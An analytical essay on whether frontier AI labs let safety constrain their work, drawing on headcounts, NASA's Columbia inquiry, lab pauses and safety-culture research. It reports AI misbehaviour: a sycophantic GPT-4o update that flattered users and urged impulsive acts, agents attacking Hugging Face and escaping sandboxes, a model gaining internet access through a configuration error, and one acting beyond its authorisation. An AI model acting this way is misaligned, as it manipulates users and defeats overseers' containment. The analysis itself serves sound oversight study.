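None of the labs publishes the number of its safety staff. For the Bloomberg Opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate it. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It found 373 people working full time on safety, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* That is at most about 3.4%. Glass.ai attributed 119 of the 373 to Anthropic.

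The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Glass.ai tried to be generous by considering people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and even participants in bug bounties, who are usually outsiders paid for reporting faults. It also used a broad definition of safety that included security and protecting users' mental health. But it would have missed people who don't describe their work online. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said the numbers were too low but declined to provide their own. xAI didn't reply.

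Anthropic complained that the estimate "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks. That may well be true, because the method is best at counting people on separate safety teams. An engineer who spends half her week fixing a scoring rule that rewards cheating probably lists herself as an engineer. A lab could therefore move its safety staff into research and appear to have fewer of them, without changing anybody's work. A lab that had cut its safety work could also give this explanation for a lower count. The labs could easily settle the matter by publishing their own numbers and saying whom they count as safety staff.

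Headcount is also a poor measure of influence. One person was the main author of the long document that sets out Claude's values. Olson objects to this in a column, but the document shapes how Claude behaves with all its users, so that person may have affected safety more than a hundred people testing filters would. Olson also mentions that a core team of about a dozen, in a workforce of around 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on proteins. Small groups can evidently do a lot if a company gives them computing power and uses their results.

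### What Columbia showed about independence

NASA had a separate safety organisation when it lost the space shuttle Columbia in February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report that August blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam.

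During the flight, engineers worried about the wing asked for pictures of it from space, but managers did not get them. The board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. Safety staff attended the meetings but mostly went along with the analysis.

The board traced part of this weakness to the fact that the shuttle's safety staff depended largely on the shuttle programme for their funding, which made it harder for them to give independent advice. NASA had created a safety office at its headquarters after losing Challenger in 1986, but that office mainly set policy and gave advice, and had no direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

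The board proposed an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. In the earlier worked example, such an authority would control the limit, so the manager who wanted design A could not raise it from 3 to 8.

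This is good support for independence, but the board also criticised NASA because the engineers who studied the safety of the whole system worked apart from mainstream engineering and had too little effect on design. NASA thus had close to the worst combination, with safety staff who depended on the programme for money and were distant from its technical decisions.

The findings suggest that the people who look for problems should work beside the engineers, while the people who can grant exceptions should have their own budget and no launch date to meet. Arguments about structure often combine these two jobs. By this standard, OpenAI's July merger brought safety staff closer to the engineers but did not make them more independent. A lab could do both by keeping safety researchers on each training team and having a separate office, with its own guaranteed share of chips, decide whether a model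 that deletes tests could proceed.

The comparison with NASA is limited because the shuttle had detailed written requirements for an independent authority to enforce, and labs have far fewer. But David Robinson, a safety lead who resigned from OpenAI, wants labs to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against any one person's mistake, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

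### Does any evidence isolate the effect of structure?

No available evidence shows that it matters where safety staff sit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied one disaster in detail and worked backwards from it. Investigators who know that a shuttle was lost will find weaknesses in the organisation that launched it, and many organisations with similar weaknesses have never had a disaster.

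The shuttle flights after Columbia also provide little evidence of whether the technical authority improved safety. NASA adopted a version of it, and the shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew. Before that, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would have been about 68% (111/113 raised to the 22nd power). NASA also changed the fuel tank and started inspecting shuttles in orbit, so even a much longer safe record wouldn't show how much the new authority had contributed.

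Comparing labs has the same problem, with even fewer cases. Anthropic and xAI organise safety differently, but they also have different leaders, staff, models and customers. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic caused incidents outside their test environments in 2026, even though the two labs are structured differently. This is some reason to doubt that structure alone prevents such incidents.

OpenAI has tried several structures, but their effects are hard to separate from those of the new leaders and stronger models that came with each change. Reorganising can also do harm, whatever structure it produces, because people lose track of who is responsible for what. ETV Bharat reported that some OpenAI employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), Wired described the teams that align OpenAI's most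 powerful models as being in the middle of a messy reorganisation just when those models were escaping their sandboxes. If safety did get worse in those months, nobody could tell whether the new structure or the upheaval was the cause.

A lab could run a small but better test. It could plant known faults in dozens of internal models, randomly assign reviewers to report either to the project's manager or to somebody outside the project, and count how many faults each group found, how soon, and how often its warnings stopped the work. The sample would be small and the reviewers might guess the purpose of the test, but it would change the reporting line while keeping the company, the models and the leaders the same.

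## What happens when safety conflicts with a schedule?

Until somebody runs a test like that, the best evidence of whether safety is a binding constraint comes from decisions in which a lab gave something up for it. To judge such a decision, outsiders need to know what staff knew at the time, who decided, and what the lab gave up. The lab is usually the main source for all of this.

### How OpenAI released a flattering model

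In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is unusually frank for a company document.

Such updates were routine, and OpenAI had released five major ones since launching GPT-4o in May 2024. For each, researchers tested many small changes to post-training separately and then combined them. The changes in this update were meant to make better use of customers' feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One added a reward signal (a score that reinforcement learning trains the model to raise) based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

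Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This can happen without anyone deciding that flattery is acceptable. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 for popularity, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. On the main signal alone, the honest answer wins by 8 to 6. If the team adds popularity at 0.6 times the weight of the main signal, the flattering answer wins by 11.4 to 11.0.

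The finished update did well on OpenAI's automated tests. A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. This test had much the same weakness as the new reward signal, because both depended on whether people liked the answers.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but no launch test measured it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

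OpenAI chose to rely on favourable numbers over a few testers' impressions. Its account doesn't name the decision-makers. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

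OpenAI's account mentions no deadline, so it isn't clear that the company sacrificed safety to meet a date. The case is closer to Columbia, where engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Holding back a routine update for another week would probably have done OpenAI little harm, but the testers' unease wasn't enough to delay it. However, the company would release almost nothing if every vague worry could stop a launch.

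Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned a trial stage for volunteers. In terms of the worked example, OpenAI moved sycophancy out of the weighted sum and made it a limit. The new rule makes a difference only if a tester's doubts can stop a launch despite good A/B results.

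### Less time to test

Two newspapers have reported that OpenAI shortened its testing to launch models sooner. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests for the original GPT-4o into about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful. In April 2025, the month of the sycophantic update, the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine a model sometimes had only days. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

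Both reports relied heavily on unnamed sources, and OpenAI's reply could be right, since automated tests can do in an afternoon what used to take a team several weeks. But automation helps least with problems nobody has thought to test for, like the one in the sycophantic update. Experts needed time with the model to notice it and enough influence to delay the launch.

California made a broader accusation when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorney general alleged that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court has yet to test that claim.

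### What Anthropic says it gave up

In an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei listed choices that he said had been commercially costly to Anthropic over the past year. Two of them concern how Anthropic releases models.

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited set of partners, who used them for defence. Amodei wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have made much more economic sense, and that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of its lead of several months. He also said that many companies used the time to secure their systems.

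Four months is a long delay in this industry, and a delay suits this hazard because defenders benefit from having such a model before attackers do. It is less certain how much Anthropic gave up by waiting. The company has told investors that customers want more computing power than it can supply, so it might have struggled to serve a powerful new model to everybody in February anyway. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

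The delay also came after training. Anthropic held back the release for safety reasons and gave something up by waiting, but a model with dangerous skills already existed inside the company. An earlier safety limit would have affected what Anthropic trained or how it prepared to contain the model.

Amodei's other example was the filters that screen biology questions. Anthropic wants to miss almost no dangerous requests, so it accepts that it will block many harmless ones. When dangerous requests are rare, even a filter with a low error rate blocks mostly harmless ones. If one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block about 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one it could catch. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, said that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are and that months of work on them haven't solved the problem.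 He also said that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

Anthropic's strict filters on biology questions are better evidence that safety is a binding constraint than the Mythos delay is. Anthropic loses customers for as long as it keeps the filters strict, and rivals profit. Outsiders can also check some of this, because any biologist with an account can see which questions Claude refuses to answer.

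Much of the rest of Amodei's list is political. He cited Anthropic's support for California's Senate Bill 53 and for controls on chip exports to China, its refusal to sell to firms under Chinese control, and his call to give the government the power to block model releases. These positions may have lost Anthropic money and allies, but they provide little evidence of whether safety shaped its models.

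Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei called the spending ordinary business, but conceded that Anthropic could have handled three matters better, including the remark and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. He still concluded that the sacrifices far outweighed the criticisms. Readers can't settle the dispute by adding up the two lists, because each man chose examples that suited his case.

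### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, the month it first had a Mythos-class model, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, the company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

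In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Amodei defends the revision as necessary for flexibility. His wider argument helps explain why he would want it. He believes Anthropic can move other companies towards safer practices by example, and can do so more effectively when it is a leader in the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. On this view, a careful company that stops alone loses its influence while the danger continues to grow.

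Calvin objects that Anthropic has abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei hasn't explained why he expects to recognise that point and act on it.

The critics are right that the revision weakens the pledge. The pledge now lapses when a rival is close, so it doesn't apply under heavy competition, when a constraint matters most. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic might seldom have a large enough lead to keep the pledge in force. The revision could still be sensible if he is right that a lone pause would achieve little.

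OpenAI already had a similar exception. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to acknowledge any such change publicly.

Nine months after the revision, Anthropic still delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Anthropic also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

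This delay came before pretraining and is the kind of pause the old pledge was supposed to guarantee. But a company can end a voluntary delay, and Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 because its agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before and because it determined on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical cyber capabilities. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested smaller models. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a frontier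 lab delaying a model specifically over cyber concerns.

Altman said OpenAI paused some training to keep a commitment to intervene when its models' capabilities began to outpace its ability to make them safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. The company's framework also required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so OpenAI was partly following its own rules. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra took no part in the July attack.

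The disruption went beyond two weeks of lost training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI described significant costs and delays to frontier research as it tightened security. The extra monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. In mid-August, a significant number of projects were still waiting for more secure environments.

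OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its finding about the model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra had reached the Critical level and says the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity. The finding changed how OpenAI trained and protected the model but didn't prevent its release.

The second pause began after 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws before starting again.

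OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after pausing them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced this on 23 October, so for about three weeks the public had good reason to think training was still paused. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

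Altman and Greg Brockman later wrote that the September pause hurt OpenAI competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. That is plausible, because chips are expensive and rivals kept training. But OpenAI could presumably have used some of the idle chips for other work, and resuming without finding the flaws might have led to a much longer pause.

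### The release OpenAI shelved

During the September pause, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things it wasn't authorised to do.

OpenAI acted on doubts from its own tests, before customers had the model. Eighteen months earlier, testers' doubts about GPT-4o had not stopped a much less important release. The fault also lay in the model's behaviour, so OpenAI couldn't fix it just by blocking criminals' requests.

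OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its permissions, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra. After a summer of bad publicity, another incident would have been very expensive. The decision is still evidence that OpenAI can give up a planned release over safety, but a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision.

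### From gates at release to gates on training

A gate is a point where work stops until somebody approves the next step. Labs have had their clearest gates at release because they assumed the main danger came from customers. A gate at release doesn't help if a model causes harm during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

The idea of requiring a safety check on training is older than those incidents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

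Suppose the team building the programming model wants to continue its run for another month. It might argue that the run won't cause serious harm outside the company because the model can't reach outside systems, staff would notice and stop it if it tried, and it shows no tendency to try. To support the first claim, the team could report how attempts to break out of the training environment had failed. To support the second, it could stage incidents and measure how quickly staff responded. The third would need tests of how the model behaves when it has a chance to cheat. A reviewer would then look for gaps, such as a test that used an old copy of the model.

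The safety case is hard to keep up to date because the model changes throughout the run, and training is meant to make it more capable. Evidence from this week's copy may not apply to next week's. The team would have to renew the case at regular intervals and stop training if it could no longer support one of the claims. Smaller trial runs can help, as they did for OpenAI in August, but only if larger models behave similarly. OpenAI calls safety cases for AI an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

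Somebody also has to be able to reject the case. A manager who wants the run to continue will more easily accept a weak argument, especially with thousands of chips already reserved. The Columbia investigators proposed an authority with its own budget and no schedule to meet, and such an authority would suit this job well.

By November OpenAI had begun to put these ideas into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, OpenAI focuses on containing the model. During internal deployment, staff give the model more access, so OpenAI relies more on testing its alignment and monitoring what it does. After public release, the company also has to protect against large-scale misuse. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that OpenAI now asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and accepts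 that this slows its releases.

OpenAI keeps frontier training off the live internet and behind several layers of isolation. Once someone gives a stop order, a central control can halt a research project's output within 35 seconds. Under rules that Help Net Security described in August, research teams should pause the affected work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from the GPT-4o launch, when the update went ahead because nobody could show that the testers' worries were justified.

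Much of this goes beyond what the law requires. OpenAI can revise its Preparedness Framework as its practices change, and Anthropic was able to drop its pledge in the same way. Both companies now want common rules. According to Mathur, Amodei has proposed legislation that would make companies assess a model's risks before training it and let regulators block the training. Altman and Brockman want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They argue that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind. Their argument is reasonable, but in making it they also admit that a company finds it hard to keep a constraint that its competitors don't share.

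### Acting before harm or after it

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o and its September pause were reactions to problems that had already occurred. Its August pause was partly a reaction to the July attack and partly a precaution against what Astra might be able to do. The Mythos delay, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's postponed pretraining were precautions, at least with respect to those models.

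In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model a week before the planned release to run more safety tests. Altman said the company could never recall the weights once they were out, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr. The vice-president leading the project said OpenAI wanted a model it could be proud of in every respect, so safety may not have been the only reason for the delay.

A delay taken as a precaution is usually better evidence that safety is a real constraint than a pause after a public failure. After a failure, a company has to reassure customers and regulators, and pausing is one way to do that. A company that delays a model that has harmed nobody gives up something even though few outsiders would have known to complain. In practice, the two cases can be hard to tell apart. Amodei says that no incident or credible concern about one led to Anthropic's pretraining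 delay, but the company's models had caused incidents earlier in 2026, and he announced the delay in an essay urging lawmakers to act.

Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months and postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, whereas OpenAI paused training twice, for two weeks and for 11 days. But OpenAI interrupted work already under way, which probably costs more per day than starting late, so the length of a delay is a poor measure of how much a company gave up.

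We know about all of these decisions because somebody publicised them. Labs have good reasons to announce their sacrifices. Amodei says many people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Labs have much less reason to mention a warning they ignored without consequences. The doubts of GPT-4o's testers became public only after the launch failed. If users had been content, the same decision would have looked like an ordinary update. Some good decisions stay hidden too, because a team that drops a dangerous design in its first week has nothing to announce.

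A lab could fill much of this gap by publishing how often staff asked to delay a training run or a launch for safety reasons, and how often they got the delay.

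## What have safety cultures changed in other industries?

No lab publishes those numbers yet, so the best figures come from industries that have recorded accidents for decades. Some researchers have studied whether workplaces with a strong safety culture have fewer accidents, and others whether accidents fall when engineers change the design of a building or a program. People often cite the two kinds of research together, but a lab could improve its culture or its designs without improving the other. Staff who take safety very seriously can still build a model with a dangerous skill, and a model without that skill can't misuse it even if the staff are careless.

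### Do workplaces with a better safety climate have fewer accidents?

Researchers can't observe shared habits directly, so they usually measure safety climate, which is what staff say in surveys about how high a priority safety is at work. An electrician might rate how strongly she agrees that her supervisor would rather finish late than skip a safety check. Researchers average her workgroup's answers and compare the result with the group's accidents.

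*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies of workers including coal miners, nurses, soldiers and hairstylists. Across 421 groups, the correlation between safety climate and accidents was −0.39, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Across 27,639 individuals, it was only −0.14. Both figures are corrected for imprecise surveys; the uncorrected figures are −0.34 and −0.11.

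With a correlation of −0.39, roughly 63% of the workgroups in the half with the better climate would also be in the half with fewer accidents, compared with 50% if climate and accidents were unrelated. This difference is useful across hundreds of workgroups, but climate doesn't reliably predict whether any one workgroup will have fewer accidents.

Some of the gap between groups and individuals may arise because most people have no accident in a given year, even at a bad employer, so individual accident records vary too little for a person's opinion to predict much.

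Christian and colleagues found no sign that the link between workers' opinions and their accidents is exaggerated when workers report both on the same form. Among groups, the correlation was −0.42 when accident data came from medical or official records and −0.21 when workers reported the accidents, though only two studies of groups relied on workers' reports.

They also found that climate was more closely related to voluntary acts, such as warning a colleague, than to following mandatory rules. Among groups, the correlations were 0.59 for voluntary acts and 0.40 for following rules, but the estimates were uncertain enough that the true values could be equal. If the difference is real, culture matters most for actions that no procedure requires, such as an engineer reporting, the evening before a launch, that a colleague tested the wrong copy of a model.

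### Which comes first, the climate or the injury?

*How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) describes safety climate as a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes, but most of the studies that Christian and colleagues combined measured climate and accidents at about the same time. In many of them, researchers asked workers about the current climate and counted injuries from the past year. If a machine crushed a colleague's hand in March, workers will probably rate the company's safety lower in June, and the injury will have caused the low climate score.

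Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated the studies by whether safety climate or injuries were measured first, and left out those where the order was unclear. Among groups, past injuries predicted climate slightly better (a correlation of −0.29, from 10 results and 251 groups) than climate predicted later injuries (−0.24, from 11 results and 448 groups).

The researchers call the difference very small, and with so few groups it could easily be chance. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found the opposite order, with −0.33 for climate predicting injuries and −0.22 for injuries predicting climate, though she combined groups and individuals. Climate and injuries probably influence each other, so quoting −0.39 as the effect of culture on accidents likely overstates it.

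A company with more money might have both newer machines and happier staff, so even measuring climate before injuries doesn't prove that climate prevents them. The psychologist Dov Zohar dealt with this problem better in an experiment at an equipment maintenance centre, published in 2002. He gave some supervisors weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety, and their managers used it to show that safety came before speed. These supervisors began to discuss safety more, their groups had fewer minor injuries, and more of their workers wore earplugs. Supervisors who didn't get the feedback didn't change. This is good evidence that managers can reduce minor injuries by changing what they pay attention to, at least in one workplace.

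Beus and colleagues also examined what the surveys asked. Among the topics with enough studies to trust, workers' belief that management was committed to safety best predicted later injuries, with a correlation of −0.30. Many surveys also asked how dangerous the job was, which reflects the type of work rather than the safety climate, since oil drilling is dangerous even at a careful company. Such questions made the link between past injuries and climate look stronger than it was.

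The accident counts are also unreliable. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment or don't want to lose a bonus. A company that encourages honest reports may therefore appear to become more dangerous as its culture improves. The evidence is weakest for serious injuries. For injuries serious enough for official records, Beus and colleagues found a correlation with safety climate of only −0.08, based on two results covering 50 groups. That is too little data to show whether climate affects serious injuries.

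### Nuclear power stations

Nuclear power is a closer comparison for a frontier lab than workplace injuries are, because the people most at risk from a lab are outside the building. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of those operating, in the summer of 2010. They analysed 2,876 responses, an average of 46 per site, to statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals."

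They then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of how well it ran in 2010 and again in 2011. The table gives the correlations for seven of these measures. With 63 sites, a correlation weaker than about 0.25 in either direction could easily be due to chance.

| Measure (lower is better) | Same year | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Staff complaints to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
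| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Worker accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Sites with better scores generally ran better, both that year and the next. Six of the 11 correlations for 2010 and seven of those for 2011 were statistically significant, far more than chance would produce. But Morrow and colleagues report these as simple correlations, so problems at a site in 2009 could explain both unhappy staff in 2010 and more shutdowns in 2011. Some of the measures depend on inspectors' judgment, and inspectors may look harder at a site with a poor reputation. Morrow and Barnes worked for the US nuclear regulator and Koves for the industry's own safety body, and both organisations already promoted safety culture.

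Staff gave their highest ratings, an average of 6.54 out of 7, to statements about their personal responsibility for safety, such as their duty to raise concerns. These ratings were unrelated to most of the performance measures. Ratings of whether colleagues had a questioning attitude, meaning that people promptly noticed and reported problems, were related to many more of the measures. Because nearly everyone agrees that safety is their responsibility, outsiders learn very little when a lab reports that its own staff agree.

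None of the 11 measures tracks nuclear accidents. Morrow and colleagues explain that such accidents are extremely rare, so the industry relies on smaller events that happen often enough to compare. It is reasonable to guess that a site with fewer unplanned shutdowns is also less likely to have a meltdown, but these data can't test that.

### One checklist, two results

Surveys describe an existing safety culture. A company that wants a better one usually starts by copying a practice from elsewhere, and the best-known test of this approach comes from surgery.

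In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on a 19-item surgical checklist from the World Health Organization. The surgical team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm details such as the patient's identity and whether they have had antibiotics. The researchers followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals around the world before the hospitals introduced the checklist, and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

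Five years later, in the same journal, David Urbach and colleagues studied surgical checklists in Ontario, which had begun requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. They compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, covering more than 100,000 operations in each period. Adjusted for differences between patients, deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, changes small enough to be due to chance. The results are consistent with a reduction of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with anything close to the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues found.

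Part of the difference may be that the original study overstated the checklist's effect. It had no comparison group, so other improvements at those eight hospitals would have looked like effects of the checklist, and people often work more carefully when researchers are watching. Ontario's death rate was also lower to begin with, which left less room for improvement. Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which miss many complications.

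The rest of the difference probably comes from how the hospitals adopted the checklist. The eight hospitals in the first study had local leaders who wanted it, trained their teams and adapted it to their own work. Even so, the share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose only from 34% to 57%. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but a nurse can tick every box without the surgeon taking part. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied medical errors, argued in an accompanying editorial that the benefit comes from doing what the list calls for, not from ticking it off.

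A Norwegian trial supports this explanation. Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist, with training, to surgical departments at two hospitals in random order. They reported in 2015 that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Kroll and colleagues warn of the same problem in AI, where they think much auditing and documentation consists of "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". A lab can quickly copy another lab's safety case template, but it may benefit no more than Ontario's hospitals did from the checklist.

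### Designing the hazard out

An architect who puts a wall around the edge of a flat roof protects every roofer who works there, even the careless ones. In 2005 the construction safety researcher Michael Behm examined investigators' reports on 224 deaths in American construction. He judged that in 42% of the cases, designers could have removed or reduced the hazard if they had thought about the builders' safety.

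This figure suggests that designers could prevent many deaths, but it doesn't measure how many they would actually prevent. Behm didn't compare buildings designed for safety with ordinary ones, and it is much easier to think of a better design after reading how somebody died. A panel of experts later reviewed a sample of the cases and agreed with his judgment about 71% of the time.

Software companies have better data, because flaws in programs are recorded. After a series of damaging attacks, Microsoft stopped much of its work on Windows in 2002 so that engineers could look for security flaws. From 2004 it required most of its products to follow its Security Development Lifecycle. Teams had to work out during design how an attacker might abuse a product, avoid risky programming functions, run automatic checks on their code, and pass a security review before release.

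Windows Vista was the first version of Windows to go through Microsoft's full security process. Microsoft counted 66 publicly known vulnerabilities in Vista during its first year, compared with 119 for Windows XP, a reduction of about 45%. But Microsoft did the counting itself, the two systems faced different attackers, and Vista differed from XP in many other ways. The process also combined early design work, training, testing and a final check, and the comparison doesn't show which of these helped. The reduction is some evidence that the process as a whole worked, but weak evidence that starting early was the reason.

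Google's work on Android isolates the effect of a design choice much better. In the older programming languages C and C++, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch, and attackers can use such mistakes to take over a phone. Rust, a newer language, has rules that prevent nearly all of these errors. Its compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program, rejects code that breaks those rules, which makes memory safety a design constraint. Programmers can switch off some of the checks in marked sections, which reviewers can examine closely.

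Memory errors caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. In November 2025 Google reported that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time. The number of memory vulnerabilities had also dropped, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google achieved these reductions mostly by writing new code in Rust and leaving the old code in place, where engineers kept finding and fixing flaws. It estimated that its Rust code had less than a thousandth as many memory vulnerabilities per line as its C and C++ code.

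Besides making code safer, the rule seems to have saved time. Google reported that engineers had to roll back medium and large changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as similar ones in C++, and that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review.

These are Google's own figures, and the company promotes Rust. Engineers also chose which projects to write in Rust, so those projects may have been easier or had better programmers. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. These problems could explain part of the difference in review time, but hardly a thousandfold difference in vulnerabilities, especially since anyone can check how the compiler blocks these errors.

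The Rust programming language was possible because researchers had worked out exactly which patterns of memory use are dangerous. Nobody can yet write a comparable rule for deception in a language model. The closest parallel to Rust in an AI lab is probably the software around the model, where engineers can make it impossible for an agent to reach a network.

### Do late fixes always cost more?

Advocates of early safety work often say that a flaw costs up to 100 times more to fix after release than during design. The figure comes from the software engineer Barry Boehm, who based it on large projects of the 1970s and gave a ratio of about 5 to 1 for small projects.

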